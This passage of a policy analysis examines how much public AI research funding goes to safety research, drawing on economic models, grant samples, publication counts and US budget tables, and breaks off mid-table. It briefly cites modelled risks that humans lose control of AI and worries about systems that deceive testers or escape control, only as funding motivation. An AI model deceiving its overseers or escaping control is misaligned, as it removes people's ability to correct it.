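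There are good reasons to doubt the model's inputs. The results depend heavily on how effective spending is, and Jones assumes this value, varying it from 0 to 99 percent in the random runs. The model also treats the first dollar as the most effective and assumes no shortage of researchers. On the other hand, the baseline gives no weight to future generations, and a 1 percent risk is well below what many AI researchers report. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

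Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach a similar conclusion about the amount governments should spend on preventing catastrophes in general, including nuclear wars and pandemics. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more, without appealing to the interests of people in the far future.

### A model of one lab's computing power

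Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a single AI lab in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The lab begins with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. At the starting split, the chance that humans lose control of AI during that period is 75 percent in the model.

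A regulator can move computing to safety from capability research or customer services, but can reduce the value of those services only up to a set limit. If the limit is 11.5 percent of the value customers would have received over the 18 months, and capability research is left unchanged, the safety share can rise to a constant 14.8 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57.7 percent.

The 14.8 percent results entirely from the limit. Gan values services by the square root of the computing that customers get, so customers who give up a fraction b of that value keep 45 × (1 − b)² percent of the lab's computing, and safety research gets the computing they lose. A looser limit gives safety a higher share. "Research computing" here means computing for capability and safety research together, which is the closest match to the R&D budgets in the proposals.

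| Service value customers give up | Safety, share of all computing | Safety, share of research computing | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 9% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 23% | 57.7% |
| 34.5% | 30.7% | 38% | 40.9% |
| 69.1% | 45.7% | 48% | 31.2% |

Reserving one third of research computing for safety would require customers to give up about 25.5 percent of the value of their services. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much people value the services compared with a lower risk, which the regulator would have to judge outside the model. In the table, risk falls with each increase in safety computing, with no jump or plateau near one third.

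The fall in risk also depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 75 percent risk and the judgment that stronger safety measures would lower it to 40 percent both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan interprets that drop as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to set how productive safety research is. Gan also assumes that half of the safety learning at the starting share needs no dedicated computing and that the other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, the extra computing reduces risk by less. Gan describes the figures as what the example's judgments imply, rather than as estimates.

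Timing matters a good deal. For the same 11.5 percent loss to customers, a rule that starts with more than a third of all computing in safety, then lowers that share in steps to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, reduces the risk to 51 percent instead of 57.7. What the lab learns early protects it for the rest of the period. Customers also lose less when computing is taken from them early, because the models they are using then are weaker. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach reduces it to about 14 percent.

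Gan's finding on constant shares supports committing to a share without waiting for more evidence much more strongly than it supports keeping that share constant. It concerns a regulator who must choose a constant share before knowing how safety research works. Gan tried 13 possibilities, which varied such things as how productive the research is and whether its lessons carry over to stronger models. In the ten where safety work didn't also advance capabilities, the share chosen without this knowledge came within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant share for each possibility, at the 11.5 percent limit. But keeping the share constant did about 6.7 points worse than starting high and tapering off.

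None of this gives a share for public budgets, because a grant programme has no paying customers to take computing from and spends much of its money on people. But some of the reasoning may carry over. If early safety knowledge protects everything that comes after it, a public funder also has a reason to spend heavily now and review the share later.

### Break-even analysis

In a March 2026 paper, RAND instead used break-even analysis to examine whether a major national investment in trustworthy AI research could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a page on the public discussion site Society Speaks.

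In a break-even analysis, the analyst calculates how much good a programme would have to do to cover its cost, rather than estimating how much it will do, and then judges whether that amount seems likely. At Jones's $10 million per life, the loss of all 340 million Americans would be valued at $3.4 quadrillion. A national programme costing $10 billion would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that loss by about 3 in a million, say from 1 percent to 0.9997 percent.

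Safety spending is harder to justify if the analyst counts only smaller accidents. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI incidents may become a regular feature of the economy, and cites earlier RAND scenarios with costs from millions of dollars to billions or more. To break even, a $10 billion programme would have to prevent ten incidents costing $1 billion each, or a thousand costing $10 million each. That is possible over a decade or two, but it requires much more than reducing a risk by a few chances in a million. The result therefore depends mostly on whether the analyst includes extinction.

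This method suits a subject where nobody can estimate the benefits with confidence, but it only tests whether a programme of a given size passes. If $10 billion passes, $5 billion might have achieved nearly as much, and $20 billion might pass as well. Converting the sum to a share also requires a choice of period. If the $10 billion were new money on top of the 2024 federal total, and any safety work already in that total were ignored, it would make up about 20 percent of federal AI research over ten years, or about 34 percent over five. The analysis could therefore be made to support a share of one third by choosing a five-year period.

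### Objections to a fixed share

Some critics would say there aren't enough safety researchers to use the money well. One third of federal AI research spending in 2024 would have been $1.3 billion, enough for roughly a thousand of the UK Alignment Project's largest awards every year. Safety's current share is far lower. *Trust Issues*, by the Federation of American Scientists, puts robustness at about 6 percent of the National Science Foundation's AI funding and interpretability at about 2 percent. If the money arrived all at once, agencies would probably fund weak proposals, or strong researchers who had merely retitled their projects.

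There is very little evidence on how serious a shortage of researchers would be. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) reports that more than 3,700 people applied for a policy fellowship whose 2026 fellows include an AI safety group. That shows plenty of interest in policy work, but it is a poor guide to how many applicants could run a laboratory. A better reply to the concern about a shortage is that the supply of researchers responds to funding. Doctoral students choose topics partly by where the grants are, and established computer scientists can move into a neighbouring field within a few years. Money can be spent on computing power sooner. This supports raising the share in steps, as the AI Futures Project suggests for companies, rather than keeping it low forever.

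A more fundamental objection is that public money should fill the gaps left by private spending, in which case a modest change in what companies spend on safety could move the right public share from 100 percent to zero. In a hypothetical country, companies spend 96 units on AI research, the government spends 4, and the ideal amount of safety research is 10. If companies spend 6 on safety, the government should devote its whole budget to it. If they spend 9, it should devote a quarter. If they spend 10 or more, it should put all its money into other AI research, such as tools for hospitals.

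This seems correct as a criticism of one third in particular, but it is hard to act on because a government rarely knows what companies spend on safety, and their research may be secret or fitted to one company's products. Independent researchers can also test claims that a company would prefer not to examine, so a dollar of private safety research doesn't fully replace a public one. The same reasoning applies to the rest of the budget. A public grant adds little to capability research that companies already fund heavily, which favours safety, but it adds a lot to applications they neglect, such as disease control in poor countries. A single percentage doesn't show these differences, so the comparison has to be made topic by topic.

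Public funding might also displace private safety spending, leaving the total much the same. ARI points to the National Institutes of Health, whose research funding increased biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. That is encouraging, but drug companies can patent what they build on public research and charge for it. AI companies have less to gain by building on public safety research, so some might use it and cut their own safety research.

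A fixed ratio also can't respond to changing needs, and Gan's model gives an idea of the resulting loss. Defenders can answer that most proposals set only a minimum, so a government may always spend more. But a minimum doesn't help when the need falls, and agencies often treat it as the expected amount. A review written into the rule, perhaps every three years, would address most of these problems, but each review would reopen the political argument that a fixed share was partly meant to avoid.

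Lastly, safety research can speed up capabilities, so a high share might bring dangerous systems sooner. Whether safety work also advances capabilities is the most important uncertainty in Gan's model. When it may, a constant share chosen in advance can leave the risk 5.9 points higher than the best informed choice would, at the 11.5 percent limit and with customers able to use freed computing at once. Knowing in advance whether the two were linked would remove that loss, while knowing whether safety research was weak wouldn't reduce it at all. Perhaps surprisingly, the informed regulator in the model buys more safety research when the link exists, because customers lose less when the work also improves the product. A public funder can respond by choosing topics carefully, but this depends on being able to tell which safety research also advances capabilities.

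### A costed sum instead

The main alternative to a fixed share is to estimate what the necessary work would cost and request that amount. One estimate is that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced AI models, needs $84 million a year. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, proposes $1.5 billion over five years for "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine machine learning with explicit logical rules. It argues that the most versatile forms of machine learning aren't reliable enough for the most sensitive uses.

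| Request | Amount per year | Share of the 2024 federal total ($3.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI estimate | $84 million | 2.2% |
| New Lines Institute | $300 million | 7.7% |
| A tenth | $390 million | 10% |
| A third | $1.3 billion | 33.3% |
| A half | $1.95 billion | 50% |

A one-third share would be more than 15 times the CAISI estimate. The two requests total $384 million, almost exactly 10 percent, but this is a coincidence and doesn't support choosing a 10 percent share. The requests cover only one agency and one approach, and leave out interpretability grants to universities, for instance. CAISI also does testing and standard-setting, which may not count as research.

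A costed sum lets legislators see what they are buying and ask afterwards whether the agency hired the staff and ran the tests. Nobody has to define "all AI research" to find out whether the money arrived, and cuts elsewhere in the budget can't make a programme look bigger. A costed sum also deals directly with the shortage of researchers, since a serious costing has to include a plan for who will do the work.

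Its weakness is that people can only cost the work they already know how to describe. A testing agency can list the models it expects to test and the engineers it needs. Research into whether a very capable system is hiding its aims is much harder to price, because nobody knows which approach will succeed. Costings may therefore favour testing and standards over basic research. A fixed sum also goes out of date. If AI companies release twice as many models, $84 million buys half as much testing per model until somebody persuades the legislature to raise it.

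A budget based on estimated costs looks clearly better than a percentage for an agency with a defined job, such as CAISI, but the choice is closer for open-ended research. A government could estimate the cost of the parts it understands and add a share of its research grants for the rest, starting at a level that current researchers can use. It would still have to choose that share by judgment, and the amount that agencies already spend on safety would be a sensible starting point.

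## What samples of grants show about the present share

The National Science Foundation posts abstracts of its grants online, so outsiders can use them to estimate how much of the money goes to AI safety. The Federation of American Scientists did this for computing grants from fiscal years 2018 to 2022. It estimated that 10 to 15 percent of the AI money each year went to "trustworthy AI", a group of topics that overlaps heavily with safety. There seems to be no better outside estimate for any public funder, but the sample is small and its last grants date from shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

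People more often quote a lower figure, 1 to 3 percent, which is a share of published papers rather than of money.

### Sorting 500 grants by hand

FAS examined the NSF's computing directorate (CISE), the agency's main funder of AI research. It searched the award database for nine terms, including "machine learning", "computer vision" and "RL" (reinforcement learning), and found about 1,000 grants a year. The search was deliberately broad to miss few AI grants, and many of the results weren't really about AI. FAS then drew 100 grants at random from each year and read their titles and abstracts.

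It gave each AI grant a main research direction, and some a second or third. Four directions counted as trustworthy AI: robustness and safety (a single category), interpretability, fairness, and privacy, which meant training models without exposing private data. An interpretability project might identify which features of a résumé lead a ranking algorithm to score it highly. Fairness covered only work on bias in the models themselves.

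FAS classified the other AI grants as capabilities or applications. A project to set a new record on a computer vision test and a computing cluster for a university both counted as capabilities. A climate study that used existing machine learning tools counted as an application. FAS discarded the grants that weren't about AI.

| What counts | Share of AI funding |
|---|---|
| Dedicated programmes only (about $20 million of nearly $800 million a year) | 2.5% |
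| Grants mainly about interpretability | About 2% |
| Grants mainly about fairness | About 2% |
| Grants mainly about robustness and safety | About 6% |
| Grants mainly about privacy | Rose from under 1% to 5% or 6% |
| All four directions, by main aim | 10–15% |
| All four directions, including second and third aims | About 18% |

The first row is a share of the whole NSF's AI spending, and the others are shares of the computing directorate's. If the directorate's 10 to 15 percent held across the agency, that share would be $80–120 million a year, four to six times what the dedicated programmes spent. General programmes therefore probably funded most of this research, and an official who added up only the programmes with "trustworthy" or "safe" in their names would miss it.

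FAS reports in its summary that privacy research grew from 0.1 percent of AI funding to about 5 percent, but in the body of the study it reports growth from under 1 percent to over 6 percent. The difference is small, but it affects the only direction in which FAS found clear growth, and many people wouldn't call privacy research safety research. The other three directions add up to about 10 percent.

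Even that 10 percent probably includes work that the researchers who asked for a third would not count as safety. They were worried about systems that deceive their testers or escape control, and a grant to help a vision model cope with unfamiliar photographs is only loosely related to that. But FAS read only abstracts, so it may have missed safety work described only in the full applications.

### How much one year's sample can show

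When somebody estimates a share p from a random sample of n grants of similar size, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 12 percent of a sample of 100 grants goes to safety, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. But FAS had to discard many of each year's 100 grants because they weren't about AI. If 60 remained, the margin would be about 8 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 4 to 20 percent. Grants also vary in size, and a few large ones can account for much of the money in a sample. If the standard deviation of grant size equals the average, the 60 grants are about as informative as 30 of equal size, and the margin grows to nearly 12 points.

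FAS found no upward or downward trend in the total and described this as the absence of dramatic shifts. That is fair, but the samples were too small to reliably show anything less dramatic. With 60 usable grants a year, the share would have had to rise from 12 percent to about 26 percent for the difference between two years to stand out from chance. Fitting a line through all five years helps a little, but it would still tend to miss a steady rise of less than about 10 points over the period, so trustworthy AI's share could have grown by half without being detected.

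The growth in privacy research is also less certain than it looks. In a sample of 60 grants, the average grant is 1.7 percent of the money, so 0.1 percent is at most one very small award, and 5 percent is about three average ones. If three privacy grants were randomly divided between two equal samples, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three landed in the later sample. FAS places the increase around 2020, so the evidence isn't limited to the first and last years, but it still consists of only a handful of grants.

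The five-year average is much more precise because it pools 300 grants, which reduces the margin of error to about 4 points, or a range of 8 to 16 percent around an estimate of 12 percent. The broadest count, 18 percent, would have a range of about 12 to 24 percent after allowing for unequal grant sizes. So the computing directorate almost certainly spent well under a third of its AI money on trustworthy AI in those years, even with fairness and privacy included.

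None of these margins accounts for disagreement about how to classify a grant, and FAS says many of its decisions were judgment calls. Two readers who agreed on nine out of ten grants would disagree on six out of 60. If one reader counted all six as safety research and the other counted none of them, their reported shares would differ by 10 percentage points.

Sampling would be a poor way to check whether an agency had met a legal minimum. Suppose a directorate makes 600 AI grants a year and an auditor wants to know whether a third of the money goes to safety, to within 3 percentage points. The auditor would have to read about 370 grants even if they were all the same size, so it would make more sense to read all 600. In *When AI Meets Science* (2026), a study of AI methods across the sciences, researchers took about half a minute per abstract to find the methods and decide whether they were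 AI, and undergraduates took about a minute. Deciding whether a grant is about safety is harder, but at five minutes each, one person could read all 600 in 50 hours.

### Counting papers instead of grants

Bengio and colleagues note that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety to show how little effort goes into it. They cite two Georgetown University sources for the figure.

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) uses a map of the scientific literature that groups papers into clusters by who cites whom. (Acharya also co-wrote the *Science* version of the letter.) A keyword search found 42 clusters with some safety content. Toner and Acharya read titles to cut these to 13, then checked a random sample of papers from each and dropped any cluster where less than 40 percent looked relevant. The remaining eight clusters contained 15,197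 papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which means training a system to work out what people want. The largest, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, such as photographs altered slightly to fool an image classifier.

Toner and Acharya describe their work as a first exploration of the field. Their clusters include some papers unrelated to safety and miss safety papers elsewhere in the map, so the total is a weak basis for a percentage.

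The other source, the Research Almanac of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), does give a percentage. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying database, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant to safety or not. They then trained a classifier to do the same for English-language AI articles in general. *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2 percent of AI research. A year later, *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. The share was still about 2 percent because AI research as a whole had also grown.

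The latest data run to 2024 and suggest a slightly higher share. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors, 21 percent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles from 2019 to 2024. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts AI research on medicine at nearly 200,000 articles, or roughly 10 percent of all AI research, which implies a total of about 2 million. Safety's share would then be just under 3 percent, but this is approximate because both percentages are rounded.

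ETO's broad definition covers bias, explainability and some governance work but leaves out most privacy research, which FAS counted. A narrower definition can still give a higher share if the comparison group is different. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis, used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences had accepted since 2019. It put fairness, explainability and truthfulness in separate categories and counted only work on advanced or misaligned AI as safety. Safety made up 4.2 percent of the papers overall, rising from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

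| Source | Papers counted | Years | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, first estimate | AI articles in English | 2017–2022 | 2% |
| ETO, second estimate | AI articles in English | 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| Calculated from ETO's latest data | AI articles in English | 2019–2024 | Just under 3% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three machine learning conferences | 2019–2026 | 4.2% |
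| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Two of the three conferences | 2026 only | 8.3% |

The comparison group probably explains much of the gap. ETO's 2 million articles include many in which doctors or engineers apply existing AI tools, while the conferences mostly publish work on AI itself. The share also varies by country. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports a safety share of 5 percent for AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, more than double the worldwide figure.

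The conference figures also suggest that FAS's estimate is out of date. Safety made up about 1 percent of the conference papers in 2022, the last year FAS covered, and its share has since grown roughly eightfold. If NSF applicants' interests shifted in the same way, the share of grants could now be well above 15 percent. It could also have stayed the same if the NSF hasn't funded the new work.

### Why papers are a poor guide to money

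Papers don't all cost the same. Suppose a funder spends 20 units of money on safety and 80 on other AI research. If each safety paper costs 2 units, because it needs expensive tests on large models, and each other paper costs 1, the funder gets 10 safety papers and 80 others, so 11 percent of its papers are about safety. If the costs were reversed, the same budget would produce 20 safety papers and 40 others, and the share would be 33 percent. Counting papers could therefore make a funder that spends 20 percent of its money on safety appear either to meet a one-third minimum or to fall far short of it.

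Publication counts also include both publicly and privately funded research. Microsoft published 326 of the safety articles in ETO's latest data, and IBM published 241. Among the conference papers, 120 on safety acknowledge Open Philanthropy, a private funder. The percentage alone therefore doesn't show how much government funding contributed to the rise to 8.3 percent.

Paper counts miss some research. ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac notes that military and commercial research often stays unpublished, and that the data include only articles with an English title or abstract. A government institute that tests models before their release may also have good reasons to keep its results secret. Papers come out years after the funder commits the money, so a new safety programme could look like a failure for its first two or three years.

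The figure of 1 to 3 percent is therefore reasonable evidence that safety is a small field, but weak evidence about any government's budget. The NSF study is the better guide to budgets, despite its much smaller sample, because it counts grants.

### Using software to find the AI grants

Reading every grant by hand is impractical across a whole government, so the OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* tests an automated method on 13 funding sources from eight countries and the European Commission. The OECD team started with existing lists of AI terms and used a language-processing tool to find words that appear in similar contexts in AI journals and grant descriptions. They removed terms that were too vague and divided the rest into clear and ambiguous terms. A grant counted as AI research if its abstract contained one clear term, such as "computer vision",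 or at least two ambiguous ones, such as "neural network", which can also mean a network of real neurons.

By this method, AI funding from the 13 sources rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. Part of that growth appears only because some funders had no data for the early years. Among funders with data for every year from 2008 to 2018, funding rose from $525 million to $2.2 billion. Agencies can also run the OECD's code on their own confidential records and share only the totals, which would help governments that don't publish their grants.

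The trial measured only the denominator of a safety share. Finding the numerator with keywords would be harder, since engineers in many fields write about "safety" and "robustness". Toner and Acharya had this problem even within machine learning. Their search omitted "distributional shift", a standard term for conditions that differ from a model's training data, because many papers on other subjects use it.

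Even the total number of AI grants, the denominator of the safety share, is hard to measure. *Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023) used a commercial database that assigns each grant to research fields, and checked a random sample of 200 records from the database by hand. It found 19,459 AI grants from US agencies between 2017 and May 2023. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, AI made up 2 percent of grants. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used a language model to read the descriptions of 58,746 NIH projects from fiscal year 2025, and put the AI share at 15.9 percent.

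Some of that difference must be real growth, but the two methods also measure different things. A hospital study that trains a model to read scans might belong to the field of radiology and still make substantial use of AI, so only the second method would count it. If 5 projects in every 1,000 were about AI safety, they would be 25 percent of the AI research on the first count and 3 percent on the second. AI's share also depends on whether one counts projects or dollars. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that AI projects received 13.4 percent more funding than others, which would put AI's share of the money nearer 18 percent.

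Schoeberl and Dohmen noted that research was still needed on which AI topics the agencies were funding. Nobody seems to have done that research for safety across the US government, or to have repeated FAS's count for later years.

### Error rates

Language models are fairly good at recognising AI research. In *When AI Meets Science*, five people coded 911 abstracts to check a model's labels. The model and the coders agreed strongly on whether a method was AI, with a kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

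Safety research is harder to identify. Other researchers independently relabelled 256 of ETO's articles, and their labels matched the original ones on only 75 percent. ETO's classifier found about 80 percent of the articles that people had marked as safety research, and about 73 percent of its safety tags were correct. Missed articles and wrong tags partly cancel out in a total, but how much depends on how common safety research is.

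A classifier that works well for trustworthy AI in general could badly overcount grants on a rare topic, such as research on AI systems that deceive their developers. Suppose it finds 80 percent of the grants on a topic and wrongly tags 3 percent of the rest. If 100 grants in 1,000 are on the topic, it tags 80 of those and 27 others, for a total of 107, which is close to the real number. If only 20 are on the topic, it tags 16 of those and 29 others, for a total of 45, which is more than twice the real number.

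Researchers can correct for errors in machine labelling by reading a random sample of the grants, comparing their labels with the machine's, and using the difference to adjust the machine's total. *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) tested this method on $126.4 billion of grants from private foundations and charities to American universities, to estimate how much of the money was for research. Three language models and a simpler program labelled 121,070 grant descriptions, and their totals ranged from $12.5 billion to $15 billion. After correction against a sample of 651 descriptions that people had read, estimates based on eight ways of using the machine labels were within $0.4 billion of one another.

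Correcting the estimate with human labels doesn't help when the readers who supply them disagree. Koomullil's three readers followed the same written instructions and gave the same answer on 77 percent of the descriptions. The estimated total varied by $3.93 billion depending on whose labels were treated as correct, which is 2.7 times the sampling interval. The readers then discussed the 152 descriptions they had disagreed on, and their joint answers gave a total of $13.49 billion.

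The foundations often described their grants in only a few words, such as "General support", so full grant abstracts should be easier to classify. But it is harder to tell whether a grant is for AI safety than whether it is for research. An agency that used a language model to report its safety share would probably benefit more from having several people settle the difficult cases together than from buying a better model.

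### Grants outside the United States

No comparable estimate of safety's share seems to exist for British, European or Chinese grants. The OECD's trial used public databases of British and EU grants, and found that the UK research councils spent between 10 and 15 percent of their funding on AI in 2019. Researchers could estimate safety's share for Britain and the EU by sampling the AI grants in those databases and classifying them as FAS did.

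Two papers worked on ways to compare research grants across countries, though neither was designed to measure safety research. *Using Artificial Intuition in Distinct, Minimalist Classification of Scientific Abstracts* (Ranka, Morstatter and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to create labels from NSF abstracts, then applied them to grants from China's main science foundation. *Cross-lingual Comparison of Research Funding Projects with Multilingual Sentence-BERT* (Kimura-Ida, 2026) studied how to match Japanese grant descriptions with American and British ones.

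The OECD paper *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* (Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on researchers' own assessments of how their work contributes to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, then applies it to grants from many countries. The same method could work for AI safety, since researchers know their projects better than anyone reading an abstract. But it would work best before a government reserves money for safety, because afterwards applicants would have a reason to describe their projects as safety research.

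## What official budget figures record and leave out

A government should be able to calculate the share of its AI research spending that goes to safety from its own accounts, without sampling grants. But no government seems to publish that share, or both the safety spending and the total AI research spending needed to calculate it. The United States publishes a fairly detailed total for AI research but no amount for safety. Canada, India, Australia and Britain have announced sums for AI safety bodies, but the only totals available for comparison are those of the funding packages that included them.

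### How the US adds up its AI research

The US total comes from a budget crosscut, a table that adds up spending on one subject across many agencies. Agencies that take part in NITRD sort their computing research into 12 categories, including AI, robotics, cybersecurity and large-scale data management. In 2024, 20 bodies reported spending in the AI category, from the NSF with $550 million to the National Archives with $200,000.

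Spending in that category is "core" AI spending. For the "crosscut" part, agencies estimate how much of each programme in the other 11 categories advances AI. NITRD's examples of core work include general methods for machine vision and security problems unique to AI, such as attacks that exploit flaws in a system's goals. Robots and human-machine interaction have their own categories, so AI spending in them counts as crosscut.

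Safety research can fall under core AI or under another category. A study of how to trick a model into pursuing the wrong goal is core AI. A study of whether doctors trust a diagnostic model too much probably belongs under human-machine interaction, and perhaps only part of its cost would be counted in the AI total.

The latest tables, which the National Science and Technology Council published in May 2026, give these amounts for 2024:

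| Agency | Core AI ($ million) | AI in other categories ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 290 | 980 | 1,270 |
| National Science Foundation | 550 | 275 | 825 |
| Department of War (formerly Defense), without DARPA | 359 | 124 | 483 |
| Department of Energy, without its nuclear weapons agency | 292 | 116 | 408 |
| DARPA, the military's advanced research agency | 322 | 0 | 322 |
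| All others | 423 | 180 | 603 |
| Total | 2,237 | 1,674 | 3,911 |

The NIH accounts for 13 percent of core spending but 32 percent of the combined total, so a floor on the combined total would depend heavily on how a medical agency estimates the AI part of its work. In the NIH's figures, AI makes up 40.3 percent of data management research, 24.3 percent of computing infrastructure and 37.7 percent of research on human-computer interaction, and these percentages are identical in 2024, in 2025 and in the request for 2026. Real portfolios vary more than that, so the NIH probably estimated each percentage once and applied it to the later years, which are projections. That is a reasonable shortcut for a budget table, but the NIH's crosscut estimate is a quarter of all federal AI research, and a change in one of those percentages would change the government's safety share even if the research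 stayed the same.

The estimate may also be far too low. For 2025 the NIH reported about $1.26 billion of AI research, under 3 percent of its roughly $47 billion budget. Nananukul and Kejriwal put the AI share for that year much higher. Applied to the whole budget, their share would come to about $8 billion, twice the official AI total for the entire government. The two counts differ partly because NITRD asks for the AI portion of a programme, while the researchers counted whole projects. Neither method is wrong, but a one-third floor would require the NIH to fund $0.4 billion of safety research under the official count and over $2.5 billion under the researchers' count.

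Official totals for the same year can also differ. NITRD's web page lists about $3.0 billion for federal AI research in 2024, including supplemental funds, based on the amounts Congress had enacted. The May 2026 tables list $3.9 billion, based on final figures. The Council says actual spending tends to exceed requests in high-priority areas, which may explain some of the $0.9 billion gap. Agencies may also have changed what they report.

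### Money the tables don't follow

The columns for different years also measure different things. The 2024 column gives final budget authority, meaning the legal power to commit money. The 2025 column gives enacted appropriations, and the 2026 column gives only the President's request. Congress then gave more than the President had requested to all five agencies examined in the Congressional Research Service's report on 2026 research funding. The $2.8 billion for 2026 is therefore a poor measure of what agencies had available that year.

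None of the columns shows obligations or outlays. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that at a House hearing in July 2026, lawmakers asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants and large gaps between planned and actual spending. Kratsios said he wasn't aware of the details. If some of those grants were for AI safety, the NSF could report that a large share of its budget authority was for safety while the researchers were still waiting for the money.

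NITRD's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) explains that the tables cover only unclassified research. If an intelligence agency secretly tested models for dangerous abilities, its spending would not appear in either the safety figure or the total.

### Why there is no safety line

One of the AI category's six focus areas, the security and resilience of AI systems, comes close to describing safety research. It covers making AI systems easier to interpret, control and steer, countering AI-driven cyberattacks, and protecting models against manipulation. Another covers standards and methods of evaluation. The Council describes both but gives no amount for any of the six.

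The closest figure to a safety budget is the AI part of the cybersecurity and privacy category, which was $151 million in 2024, or 3.9 percent of the total. It is nearly useless as a measure of safety's share because it probably includes work that uses AI to detect intruders in ordinary networks. It also leaves out interpretability, as well as research on attacks unique to AI, which NITRD's rules count as core AI.

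Another possible stand-in is the figure for all AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. It came to $52 million in 2024, or 1.3 percent of the federal total, and much of that is ordinary measurement science. The $52 million is also well short of the $84 million a year that CAISI alone needs, by one estimate.

The fourth of nine strategies in the 2023 update to the national AI research plan is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. When NITRD reviewed progress on the plan in 2024, it made a table of 21 agencies and put an X wherever an agency had made "some level of effort", which could mean anything from a single workshop to a $50 million programme. Eleven agencies have an X for safety and security, compared with 18 for long-term fundamental research.

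The goal has no spending figure because agencies report money by the 12 technical categories and activities by the nine strategies, and nobody has linked the two. Linking them would take some work because a single project often serves several strategies. For example, a $10 million project that tests medical AI for dangerous errors and publishes the results as a benchmark would serve both the safety and measurement strategies. If the agency reported the full amount under both, the strategy totals would add up to more than it had spent, so it would need a rule for choosing one strategy or dividing the cost.

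NITRD already gives separate figures for some subjects. Its 2026 tables show $363 million for advanced wireless research in 2024, though that research is only part of the communication networks category. An earlier set showed the National AI Research Institutes, a group of university centres led by the NSF, which received $118.5 million in 2023. The agencies could report safety spending the same way if somebody required it.

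### What the law requires

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 requires a committee of federal agencies to write a strategic plan with goals, priorities and metrics, and to update it at least every three years, according to govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. The plan must cover how agencies will support research on safety, security, bias and other social questions. Each year the committee must also propose a coordinated budget that balances funding well enough to meet the plan's goals.

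The committee must report to Congress within 90 days of the President's budget request. The report must include a summary budget for that year and the one before, with spending broken down for five departments and the NSF. The Act doesn't require a breakdown by topic, so the report can comply without listing safety spending separately.

The National AI Advisory Committee, also created by the Act, must advise the President on the balance of funding across the whole effort and on whether that effort deals adequately with safety. It has no official figure for how much funding safety receives.

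The government still publishes the tables, but late. The President sent Congress the 2026 request on 2 May 2025, so the report on it was due by the end of July. It appeared about nine months late, when the fiscal year it described was more than half over. The previous edition was also late. The President sent the 2025 request in March 2024, and an appendix to the report on it, NITRD's *FY2025 IWG Priorities and Associated Programs/Activities* (2024), is dated November. No edition for the 2027 request seems to have appeared yet. The 2026 edition also refers readers to an NSF web page for information about the AI institutes, which used to have their own table.

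A delay like this would make the tables a weak way to enforce a floor. Congress would often vote on the next budget before it knew what share the last request had set aside, and it would learn the final amounts even later.

### International statistics have no class for AI

Other governments' figures are harder to use, because the standard international schemes have no category for AI. The OECD's manual sorts government research budgets into 14 social objectives, including health, energy, defence and the general advancement of knowledge. Statisticians can also sort research by scientific field, where the closest class is computer and information sciences.

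Neither scheme has a class for AI or for AI safety. A university grant for interpretability would probably count as the general advancement of knowledge under the first and as computer science under the second, in the same class as research on databases. A project on AI in hospitals might count as health and one on drones as defence, so adding up every OECD country's tables would not give a total for AI.

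US research statistics have a similar gap. NCSES, the federal statistics agency for science, sorts research money by budget function, meaning the broad headings of the federal budget, such as Medicare or community development. These headings show how much research serves health or defence, and they have been stable enough to allow comparisons across decades. They don't show spending on a new technology that cuts across all of them, which is presumably why the OECD's team had to search the text of grants to estimate AI funding.

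### Four national budget lines

Without a proper total, the obvious shortcut is to divide the money a government has announced for an AI safety body by the size of the wider AI package.

| Safety line | Amount | Package | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI safety institute (2024) | C$50 million | C$2.4 billion | 2% |
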